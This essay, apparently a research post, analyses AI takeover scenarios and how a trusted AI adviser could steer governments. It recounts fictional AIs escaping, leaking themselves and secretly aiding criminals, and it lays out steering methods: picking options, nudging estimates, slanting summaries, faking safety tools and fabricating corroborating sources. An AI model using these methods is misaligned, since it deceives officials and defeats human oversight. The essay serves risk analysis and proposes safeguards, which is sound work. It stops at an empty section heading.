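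Agent-4 escapes before the freeze. On 5 November it leaks itself onto public websites, so that any government with enough computing power can run it, and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them they are right not to trust it completely, but should trust the United States even less. It offers technology that would temporarily put them on par with the United States, says they can watch everything it does, and reminds them they can switch it off. To leaders open to temptation, it also mentions personal and political gain.

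The United States threatens sanctions and offers an alternative. Governments that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4 get access to Elara-3 and a share of the 15 percent of American AI computing power set aside for them. America's closest allies also get limited votes on the Oversight Committee. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen others, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4 cautiously for low-stakes tasks.

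The governments soon become less cautious. Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, and governments that then use it for policing see crime fall sharply. As fear of war grows, many of them let it control targeting for drones and cruise missiles. All of this happens in less than a month, which is very fast for a defence ministry that began with low-stakes tasks.

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if America keeps advancing its AI. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal. It argues that governments can often dismiss such threats because the people making them fear retaliation, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of these threats and do not fear retaliation. The two AIs are willing to bargain because they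 put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent and expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon.

The three AIs agree to divide the resources of space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the remaining quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 reports everything to the White House, which approves. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their own governments only about the public arms-control treaty. Humanity survives and prospers but permanently loses three-quarters of those resources, and China's rulers later lose power because Deep-2 has betrayed them.

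Veld expects the effects of good and bad advice to accumulate. Washington makes better decisions once it consults Elara-3, while governments that consult Agent-4 or Deep-2 make steadily worse ones. But the White House also depends on its adviser. Elara-3 negotiates the division of space before informing the President, who could hardly check its account of what the other AIs threatened or would accept. The arrangement is safe for Americans because Elara-3 is honest. Veld says the scenario turns out this way partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

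He is unsure whether having more AI companies helps overall. Competition makes it more likely that an aligned AI exists somewhere, but also that a misaligned one does. An aligned AI benefits from telling the truth and from human support, but it has to ask permission for important steps and will not break the law. A misaligned AI can do harm whenever that is useful to it. In the story, competition also gives Agent-4 an ally and many governments that fear being left behind.

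In remarks accompanying the scenario, Kokotajlo calls the pace a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic, though he says similar upheavals happen often in the group's tabletop exercises. One reader objected that Veld gives the public and the government far too much credit. The reader argued that people would forget four hospital deaths within days, and that it would take about 10,000 to cause the change Veld describes. The reader also cited a survey in which 45 percent thought ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database, and expected whoever is in power not to care until it was too late. Officials are not quite that indifferent, since Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project, but holding a hearing is a much smaller step for a government than shutting down its most capable AI.

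### States that depend on AI without a plot

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, before *AI 2027*. It is an argument about how institutions work, with no dates or characters, so it is not strictly a takeover scenario. The argument does not require any AI system to scheme or seize anything.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that states serve their citizens partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they have needed people to pay taxes, fight in wars and staff government offices. People who are needed can withhold their cooperation. If AI does most of the work, a government can fund itself with taxes from AI companies. If AI also replaces soldiers, police and civil servants, strikes and mutinies have less effect, and fewer people inside the state can refuse an order. The state then has less reason to do what citizens want,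 even if they keep the vote.

In this account, officials come to depend on AI for ordinary reasons. A ministry that uses it works faster and more cheaply than one that doesn't, and countries fear falling behind their neighbours if they hold back. As AI systems draft more of the rules, people may need AI to understand those rules. Human influence can shrink overall even when each decision to hand over more work is sensible and the advice is honest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar worry, saying that society could come to rely on systems it does not understand and drift in a strange direction "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025).

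The paper discusses states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent, because many of them depend little on their citizens' taxes and give those citizens little say. Norway is a counterexample, since it was an established democracy before it found oil and still is one. A country with strong institutions might therefore keep control of an AI-run state if it acted while its citizens still had leverage. Catching a lying AI, as researchers do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would not be enough, because an honest adviser would pass every test for deception.

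*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, does not make the AI an adviser to leaders in its extinction story. According to SuperSummary's retelling, an AI called Sable relies on theft, blackmail and an engineered virus, and the closest it comes to advising officials is influencing lobbyists.

### The scenarios side by side

The competing-AIs story has two rows here because its advisers want different things.

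| Scenario | Who is advised | What the adviser wants | Why it is trusted | What resists it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain's leaders, then senior US officials | A world that is safe for Agent-4 | Useful work, faked safety evidence, fear of China | Safety researchers, some legislators, officials who refuse to use it | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |
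| AI Futures Project, chief executive | The chief executive, the Oversight Committee and, partly through him, the President | To serve the chief executive | Clean audits, lack of a better AI, the race with China | Rival chief executives, a reluctant military | The chief executive rules from behind the President |
| AI Futures Project, Agent-4 and Deep-2 | China, and more than a dozen other governments | Control of the world, or a large share of space | Distrust of America, fear of being left behind, success against crime | A shutdown order, sanctions, inspections, a rival AI | The two AIs get three-quarters of space |
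| AI Futures Project, Elara-3 | The White House | To serve the United States | Repeated tests and a record of honesty | Strict controls at first, leaders tempted to ignore foreign threats | A US-led world government with a quarter of space |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | States in general | Nothing beyond its assigned tasks | It is faster and cheaper than human staff | Voters and workers, for as long as the state needs them | People slowly lose influence over the state, perhaps for good |

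## Why officials in these stories come to rely on the AI so fast

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, most senior officials trust Agent-5 within a few months of first talking to it. Few human advisers gain trust that quickly. It happens for several reasons, and addressing one may not address the others. For example, an official with plenty of time to check the AI's work might still skip the checks for fear of falling behind a rival.

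*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (Rushing, 2026) examines these causes more closely than the scenario does. Cody Rushing has run tabletop exercises designed by the AI 2027 team, in which players have to decide how persuasive the AIs are once they outperform people at every remote job. Rushing thinks most players guess too low. The post deliberately assumes a bad case, in which the AI is trying hard to convince officials of particular falsehoods and nobody has taken precautions.

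### A record of good advice

Rushing imagines a politician who comes to trust an AI much as OpenBrain's staff come to trust Agent-3. The politician dismisses the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the AI spends hours helping to limit the damage. From then on, the politician listens when the AI objects. When it later falsely claims that a longtime aide is disloyal, the claim looks much like earlier ones that were surprising but true.

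A politician who sees an AI give 50 correct answers in a row has strong evidence that it is better than a mediocre adviser, because an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time would do this only about once in 70,000 attempts. The streak is much weaker evidence about whose interests the AI serves.

Suppose an official is 90 percent confident that an adviser is loyal. The official asks it 50 questions, checks the answers and finds them all correct. If a loyal adviser would always get such questions right, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives a new confidence of

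0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × q)

where q is the chance that a disloyal adviser would also have got all 50 right. If a disloyal adviser answers checkable questions just as well, q is 1 and the official's confidence stays at 90 percent. If it would slip on 2 percent of them, q is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36, and confidence rises to about 96 percent. That still leaves about 1 chance in 25 that the adviser is disloyal. If every department consults copies of the same AI, it is a 1 in 25 chance that all of their advisers are disloyal at once.

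A longer record would help a lot against a clumsy adviser. With the same 2 percent rate of slips, 200 clean answers would raise confidence to 99.8 percent. But a disloyal AI that wants to gain trust has good reason not to slip on anything an official can check. In AI 2027, training pushes the AIs to behave well where they can be checked, even before they scheme, because graders can tell honest answers from honest-looking ones only on a narrow range of questions. Agent-3 passes its honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, but on politics it agrees with what it knows the user believes.

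Loyal advisers also make mistakes, so a bad answer is easy to excuse. If a loyal adviser gets 2 percent of answers wrong and a disloyal one 4 percent, an official who was 90 percent confident of the adviser's loyalty should still be about 82 percent confident after one wrong answer. Most officials would put it down to an ordinary error, and they would usually be right.

Current AIs already do worse when their work is hard to check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the output of Anthropic's AIs on very hard tasks as quite often extremely misleading, though its writer has seen no clear, deliberate lies from them. The cause may be sloppiness rather than disloyalty, but an official would still be wrong to assume that an AI's record on easy questions will hold for hard ones.

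Officials could make the record more useful by scoring each kind of question separately and giving extra weight to questions that a loyal and a disloyal adviser would answer differently. One such question is whether the government should buy a competing AI, provided that someone who doesn't use the adviser judges the answer. Rushing also calls for outside researchers to test whether models tell the truth and to publicise any lies widely enough that the government learns of them.

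### Fear of losing to people who use it

Rushing's main argument is about incentives, and it works even if no official is gullible:

1. The AI gives better advice than anyone else, and gives it faster.
2. Checking its advice takes time, so an official who distrusts it acts more slowly than one who doesn't.
3. Officials compete for votes, budgets and promotions, and governments compete for military advantage.
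4. Distrustful officials therefore lose ground, until they drop their distrust or more trusting people replace them.

The better the AI is, the more officials lose by distrusting it. Rushing doubts that a second AI would reliably change this. If two AIs contradicted each other in front of an official, the official might work out a way to settle such disputes, but might instead pick a favourite, dismiss the incident as a glitch or stop trusting both. Officials who stopped trusting both would fall behind.

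In the comments, Rushing conceded that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, since much of its influence would come from visible success and control over what people read. A commenter replied that "temptation to defer" would then be a better name for the problem. That seems right. An experiment that found AIs to be poor at changing minds would count against a story about persuasion, but it would do little to weaken the argument that officials are tempted to defer.

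The fourth step is too slow for AI 2027. Elections and promotions remove people over years, while the scenario's officials come to rely on the AI within months. Officials would have to adopt it because they expected to lose, before many of them had lost. That could happen, since a colleague's faster and more polished work is visible within a week, though it might take years to find out whether the colleague's decisions were any better.

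The second step treats distrust as all or nothing. Suppose an official makes 200 decisions a week with the AI's help, and five of them would be hard to reverse. Checking only those five independently would take little time, and a more trusting rival would gain only a small advantage. Replying to a related question in the comments, Rushing says that many decisions might do great harm together even if none of them is catastrophic alone, and a check on the big ones would miss that. In an arms race, decisions that are hard to reverse are often urgent too. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent when the Oversight Committee votes, so a six-week review would use up most of its lead. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger for a race between superpowers than for, say, a reform of farm subsidies.

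A rule that made everyone check the AI's advice would weaken the incentive to skip checking, because nobody would fall behind by doing it. Congress could impose such a rule on all federal agencies. The United States and China would need a treaty, like the one the President refuses in the race ending.

### An earlier decision that it is safe

When cabinet members first meet Agent-5, its safety seems settled, and they have no obvious reason to question it. Months earlier, in April 2027, the general attitude at OpenBrain is that the company's safety methods seem to work well enough, so anyone who disagrees has to show why. Agent-5 then only has to supply arguments for something that many important people already believe.

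The earlier decision looks better with every month without a disaster, and by 2029 trust in the AIs grows with each week in which they do nothing dramatic. But quiet weeks, like the 50 correct answers, are not evidence of loyalty if a disloyal AI would behave just as well.

The approval also covers less than people assume. The Oversight Committee voted on Agent-4, and Agent-5 is a new kind of system. Before Agent-5's public release in 2028, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to release) shows that it would refuse malicious requests. A disloyal AI could easily meet that standard, since it would have no reason to help terrorists either.

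Approval could instead lapse with each new model, so the company would have to make its case again to reviewers who took no part in the earlier decision. They would find it easier to reach a different decision because they would not be admitting a mistake. They would still need evidence from a source other than the AI.

### Too little time to check

In April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If checking takes three days for each day of work, a full-time reviewer can cover at most a third of it. Help from the weaker Agent-2 reduces the reviewers' work, but the AIs' lead over their checkers keeps growing. AI 2027 estimates that the Agent-5 collective lives through a century in the first half of 2028.

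Real politicians are already short of time. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares language models' reasoning with the official explanations attached to Romanian bills, starts from the problem that legislators have limited time to handle a growing number of proposals, amendments and requests from constituents. A commenter on Rushing's post pointed to a British police force that cited a football match invented by an AI when it banned visiting Israeli fans. Checking whether a match took place is easy, so officials who lack time or curiosity can miss an AI's errors even when it isn't trying to deceive them.

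An office that can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose it gets 1,000 recommendations a year from an AI and has people investigate 50 of them from scratch. If the AI slants 20 of the 1,000, there is about a 64 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If it slants only three, the chance falls to about 14 percent. Provided that the investigators can recognise a slant, sampling would work fairly well against an AI that slants its advice often, but badly against one that is dishonest only on a few important occasions. Rushing presents the second case as the most worrying.

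Longer deadlines would help too, and governments could choose to extend many of them. The hardest to extend are those that depend on what a rival country is doing.

### Daily dependence

An official can doubt an adviser and still be unable to work without it. AI 2027 compares losing access to Agent-5 to having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by your best friend. By July 2027 in the scenario, a tenth of Americans, mostly young people, already consider an AI a close friend. Agent-5 is a more engaging conversation partner than any human.

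The practical side of reliance seems more important for governments, because an organisation that uses AI for long enough may no longer have the people to do the work by hand. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions an American army corps in which 20 people using AI-assisted targeting software matched the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If the software turned out to be untrustworthy, the corps couldn't quickly find the roughly 2,000 extra people it would need. The longer an organisation relies on AI, the harder it is to stop, even if nobody's trust in the system has grown.

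Rushing expects a capable AI to combine the jobs of executive assistant and trusted adviser, so it would also summarise the documents and conversations an official would need to question its advice. The post cites the blogger Dynomight, who came to take AI persuasion more seriously partly because opting out of AI would be painful and everyone else would be using it.

Governments could limit dependence by keeping some staff in practice, buying from more than one supplier and holding regular drills in which an office works without its AI. Rushing also advises against huge memory banks that copies of an AI share across government. These measures cost money and slow work every year, and they look wasteful as long as the AI behaves well. But governments will sometimes pay for such precautions, as they do when armies train for the loss of satellite navigation.

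### How people take advice from machines

Researchers have found that people rely on machines' advice both too much and too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence is against it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even though the machine is more reliable. This often happens after people see the machine make a mistake. Psychologists also use the term *algorithm appreciation* for the tendency to give advice more weight when people believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

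Aversion to automation and automation bias have both led to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame the Patriot accidents on faulty automatic identification and a habit of leaving the system on its automated settings.

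For numerical advice, a common measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a minister expects a new benefit to cost 400 million, an AI adviser estimates 600 million, and the minister settles on 550 million. The weight of advice is (550 − 400) / (600 − 400), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the minister ignored the advice, and 1 means the minister adopted it completely. A high weight is appropriate if the adviser is good. The formula requires an initial estimate, so it can't measure the most complete kind of reliance, in which an official asks the AI before forming any view.

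Horowitz and Kahn studied yes-or-no judgements, so they measured how often people switched their answers. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could switch or keep their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether its recommendation was right.

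Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time on an AI's advice, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

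A fully trained human analyst changed the most minds, but when the adviser was still in training, participants listened more to an AI than to a human. Some of the advice was right, so participants were often sensible to change their minds. The figures therefore measure willingness to follow advice rather than error.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's answer against a printed guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 percent, but the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a model that adjusts for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate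 that when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the matched public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, but the experiment can't show that it does. The public sample had answered three years earlier and got only 52 percent of its practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups persisted after the researchers controlled for practice scores.

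They also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is doubtful, so it offers little reassurance about deference. Only about half of the advice was right, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes many rounds in which participants kept a right answer they had already given.

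### Would heads of government do the same?

Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly low-level personnel, not for elites in the White House. They defend their use of the general public partly by arguing that elites don't yet have decades of experience with AI that would make them decide differently. That is a fair argument about first reactions, but a president's first reaction to Agent-5 matters less than what happens after several months of excellent advice. The survey, which took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, can't measure the effect of those months.

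Experience with a very good adviser could make officials even less alert to its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Agent-5 would be an extreme case of a constantly accurate aid, because it makes very few of the visible mistakes that keep users alert.

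Neither experiment involved a language model that could explain its advice or answer objections, though explanations do not always help. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the best designs get users to think critically and verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In AI 2027, Agent-4 gives OpenBrain's staff needlessly confusing explanations of its research.

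Heads of government have protections that the participants lacked, including staff who can investigate, opponents eager to expose a blunder, and long experience of people who flatter and mislead them. In the scenario, that experience leads the President to question the AIs' loyalty, but he has to rely on OpenBrain for the answer. The cadets could check the AI's recommendation against a printed guide, but a president who hears that China is building a terrifying new weapon has no comparable reference. Staff with their own sources could check the claim for him. If they all consulted the same AI, though, three departments might confirm the claim without any of them having checked it.

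The experiments make it plausible that officials would defer quickly to an AI on routine questions that they find hard to judge. They give much less support to the idea that, within about six months, the authorities would accept almost everything an AI recommended about weapons and war. Deference that broad would have to come mainly from the race with China and the shortage of time, and institutions would have to go along with it. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's standing procedures could require its officers to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. Even officers with no automation bias would then follow bad advice, because their superiors had ordered them to.

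## How a trusted adviser could steer decisions without being noticed

An AI that officials trust gains power over a government only if it can steer their decisions towards its own aims. In the takeover scenarios, it does this mostly by influencing what officials see when they decide, in ways that look like ordinary staff work. It seldom tries to argue anyone out of a firm belief.

### The means of steering

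The simplest method is to choose which options an official sees. Suppose there are ten ways to respond to a Chinese weapons programme and a defence secretary has time to consider three. If the adviser picks the three, the secretary can choose freely among them and still end up with one that serves the adviser's goals. *AI 2027* gives a larger example, in which the American and Chinese AIs themselves propose that Consensus-1 replace them. International monitors then verify that the old systems are replaced, but this doesn't change the new system's goals.

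An adviser can also skew its estimates slightly. Suppose a minister will approve a project if its chance of failure is below 10 percent. The adviser's honest estimate is 12 percent, but it reports 9, and the minister approves. One failed project could not prove the estimate wrong. But if the honest estimate were 30 percent, taking three points off would not change the decision. An adviser that wants to stay unnoticed can therefore tip close decisions, but it can't push through a plan with obvious faults. Governments make many close decisions, though, so an adviser that tipped most of them could make a lot of progress toward its own goals.

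A misaligned AI could also steer decisions through the summaries it writes. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing expects the AI to decide what busy politicians read, so it could leave out a counterargument or summarise it uncharitably. A regulator's forty-page objection might become "the regulator would like more time". That could be true, and the official would have to read all forty pages to find out what was missing. Rushing suspects that an AI often wouldn't need to lie, because it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest, but admits to having no strong argument for this. If this is right, a test for false statements would miss much of the steering.

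Agent-5 also arranges trades of favours. It tells one official that a certain senator might support the official's agenda in return for help with something she wants. Copies of Agent-5 advise many of the people involved, so it can work out what each would accept. Party whips do a similar job, but everyone knows which side they are on. If Agent-5 invented an offer, officials could find out by talking to each other. It would be safer for Agent-5 to pass on real offers and never mention the bargains it doesn't like.

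Finally, the AI can supply the evidence by which people judge it, as Agent-5 does with its fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. False safety evidence protects the adviser through all later decisions, while a slanted summary might sway only one. In principle this is the easiest method to block, since people could insist on building and running the tests themselves. But by November 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's researchers no longer understand the work well enough to do that.

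### How much skill it would take

None of this requires *superpersuasion*, a hypothetical ability to persuade people far better than the most persuasive humans can. *AI 2027* leaves it out because its authors aren't sure that even a superintelligence could superpersuade a typical person. They reply "Well, maybe!" to sceptics who can't believe that text on a screen could make them betray their country.

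Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the AI Box experiment for readers who are certain they could resist an AI's persuasion. In this game, one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The second player only has to keep refusing, yet some have lost. The game is weak evidence about governments, since the players chose to take part and had far less at stake than a government would.

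The scenario claims that a typical corporate lobbyist's skill at "politics, lobbying, strategy, charisma, etc." would be enough. Parts of the plot support this. OpenBrain's human leaders talk the President out of the pause without being unusually persuasive, and the Oversight Committee already wants to believe that things are fine. A competent lobbyist could also manage the favours, given the AI's access to everyone's plans.

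The claim is believable for charm and argument, but not for the parts of the plot that require more skill. The fake tool has to fool alignment researchers in every test case, which takes great technical skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland also list command and control among Agent-5's military uses in 2028, because it proves to be by far the best American strategist in every wargame. Generals would have much less reason to hand over command to a system that understood strategy only as well as a lobbyist does.

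Agent-5 also has a much better position than any lobbyist. It runs as 400,000 copies with a shared memory, and officials talk to it for hours a day. A lobbyist might get half an hour with a senator, who knows which company is paying and weighs the advice with that in mind. The senator thinks of Agent-5 as a member of staff. Much of Agent-5's influence may therefore come from its position rather than its abilities.

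### What happens when the listener knows the bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed how much a better-informed adviser can tell a listener when the two want different things. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because the adviser gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener can't verify it. They found that the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth, even when it knows the exact value.

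Suppose a president has to decide how many missile interceptors to buy. The country needs between 0 and 1,000, with every number equally likely, and only the adviser knows the actual number. The president wants to buy exactly what is needed, while the adviser always wants 50 more. Measured in thousands, the need and the president's ideal purchase are both t, and the adviser's ideal purchase is t + b, where the bias b is 0.05. In the standard version of the model, each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual purchase and its ideal.

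Suppose the adviser wants the president to buy more than the president would otherwise choose. If the president believed exact figures, the adviser would add 50 to each one. The president would expect this and subtract 50, the adviser would add more, and the figures would soon be meaningless. The president can still believe broad ranges, because claiming the next range up would lead the president to buy far more than even the adviser wants.

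When the need is exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the adviser must be equally happy to report either, or it would start to misreport needs close to the boundary. The president buys the midpoint of whichever range the adviser reports. From these two conditions it follows that each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fit into a total width of 1 with some room left for the first range, so

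2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three distinguishable messages. They mean roughly "under 133", "133 to 467" and "over 467", and the president buys 67, 300 or 733 in response. With b = 0.25, even two ranges are too many, because the left side is exactly 1. The adviser can then send only one message, and the president learns nothing from it.

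An adviser gains nothing on average from a bias the president knows about. Over many such decisions, the president given three ranges buys an average of 500 interceptors, which is also the average need. The bias makes the advice vaguer, which leaves both of them worse off.

But if the president wrongly thinks that b is zero, the adviser can add 50 to nearly every figure and get exactly what it wants. Slight suspicion would not help much, because if the president took a few interceptors off each figure, an adviser that foresaw this could add them back.

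Trusting such an adviser can still be better than suspecting it. The trusting president buys about 50 too many each time, while the suspicious one, who gets only three messages, has a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 126. An official who defers to a slightly biased expert may therefore be acting sensibly, and might keep deferring even after learning about the bias.

The takeover scenarios depend on officials misjudging the AI's bias, which is large on only a few questions, such as whether to give the AI more factories. On the thousands of other questions they ask, the bias may be close to zero, and officials naturally judge the AI by those answers. If the President knew what Agent-5 wanted, he would learn very little from its warnings about Chinese weapons and would have to find out about the weapons some other way.

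The model leaves out things that could help either the adviser or the listener. Its listener reasons perfectly and makes one decision about one number. Its adviser can only talk, whereas Agent-5 can also produce documents, prototypes and test results. Officials can check some of that material if they have the time and know what to look for.

### Six sources with one origin

In Rushing's story of the politician and the longtime aide, the AI makes its false claim that the aide is disloyal look well supported over a month. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work for a week and is leaving a lot of his work to his own AI. A think tank report uses compelling graphs to show that the aide's foreign policy advice has always been poor. Constituents fill the politician's inbox with demands for action on the issue the aide said to ignore.

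In one takeover scenario, a politician asks the AI for evidence against a claim, and it presents the weakest counterarguments it can find. By then, six other sources have backed up the claim, all of which trace back in some way to the same AI. The report is fabricated, some of the emails are real and others synthetic, and algorithms have amplified them all.

Six sources that make the same mistakes are worth much less than six independent ones. If all the sources are equally reliable and each pair's errors have the same correlation, ρ, then n sources carry the weight of

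n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and six sources count as six. With ρ = 0.9 they count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.9), or about 1.1. More sources of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand of them could not count for more than 1 / 0.9, which is also about 1.1.

Suppose the politician initially sees a 5 percent chance that the aide is disloyal, and each source alone would triple the odds. Six independent sources would multiply the odds by 729 (3 to the sixth power), raising the probability to about 97 percent. If the six sources together carried the weight of only 1.1 independent ones, they would raise it to about 15 percent. A 15 percent chance would justify asking some questions, but not firing anyone.

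The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, since the story gives no figures. With a correlation of 0.5, the six would count as about 1.7 sources. The politician would not know the correlation either, because each source looks separate. The best way to estimate it is to ask how each source came to its view. The chief of staff did notice that the aide was away, but the aide could have been ill, and leaving work to an AI is hardly suspicious in an office where everyone does it. Somebody could compare the think tank's graphs with the aide's old memos and phone twenty of the constituents. Intelligence agencies call this problem circular reporting, and their analysts learn to look for it.

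These checks might take a day or two, which isn't long for a decision about a longtime aide. The story is weakest where the politician fails to make them. Rushing answers that nothing distinguishes this claim from the AI's earlier good advice. The post also cites how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe, as an example of people keeping a false belief that others try to correct. But the executives had a financial interest in saying so. The politician, who stands to lose a loyal aide, has a good reason to want the truth, and the aide has an even better reason to provide it.

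### Experiments on persuasion

AI systems have recently become very good at open persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and compared their change in agreement with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

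The human persuaders had money at stake, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
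| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs shifted opinions by about 13 points overall. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

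In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. People were giving away real money, but at most £1.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well across the groups of persuaders. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' sense that a persuader had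 made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

An AI adviser could steer a decision unnoticed by burying it in plausible detail, especially if the official reads its briefings alone. Limiting the length of briefings might be a useful safeguard because a minister's staff would have fewer claims to check, but it would also give the adviser more excuse to leave things out.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

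Persuasion that wears off can still work for an adviser that talks to an official every day, because the official may sign an order an hour after the conversation. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, points out that a persuader doesn't need to change someone's mind permanently at once. It is enough if the person trusts it more than other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. The essay predicts that people will resist brief attempts by strangers, partly because humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. It treats as a more serious risk an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters and gradually comes to filter its user's news. The essay gives a 30 percent chance that such an assistant will be possible at least a year before AIs can plan strategically over long periods, but calls its numbers "very made-up".

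In the experiments, the AI had to argue for one side to online survey participants and strangers. A minister knows more about the subject, but this may not help much. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

The scenarios depend on a senior official taking advice from one AI for months without suspecting that it is trying to change the outcome, and no study has tested that situation. The effect could be larger than in a 14-minute chat, because the official trusts the AI and hears from it constantly, or smaller, because a minister's department, opponents and journalists will notice a strange decision. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations and higher stakes as questions for future research.

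Researchers could partly test this kind of influence without experimenting on a real government. They could have experienced civil servants run a simulated ministry for several weeks, give half of them an assistant that quietly slants its summaries, then compare the two groups' decisions and count how many people noticed the slant. If hardly any decisions changed, or most people noticed, a takeover through a trusted adviser would look considerably less plausible.

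### Slanted advice that nobody planned

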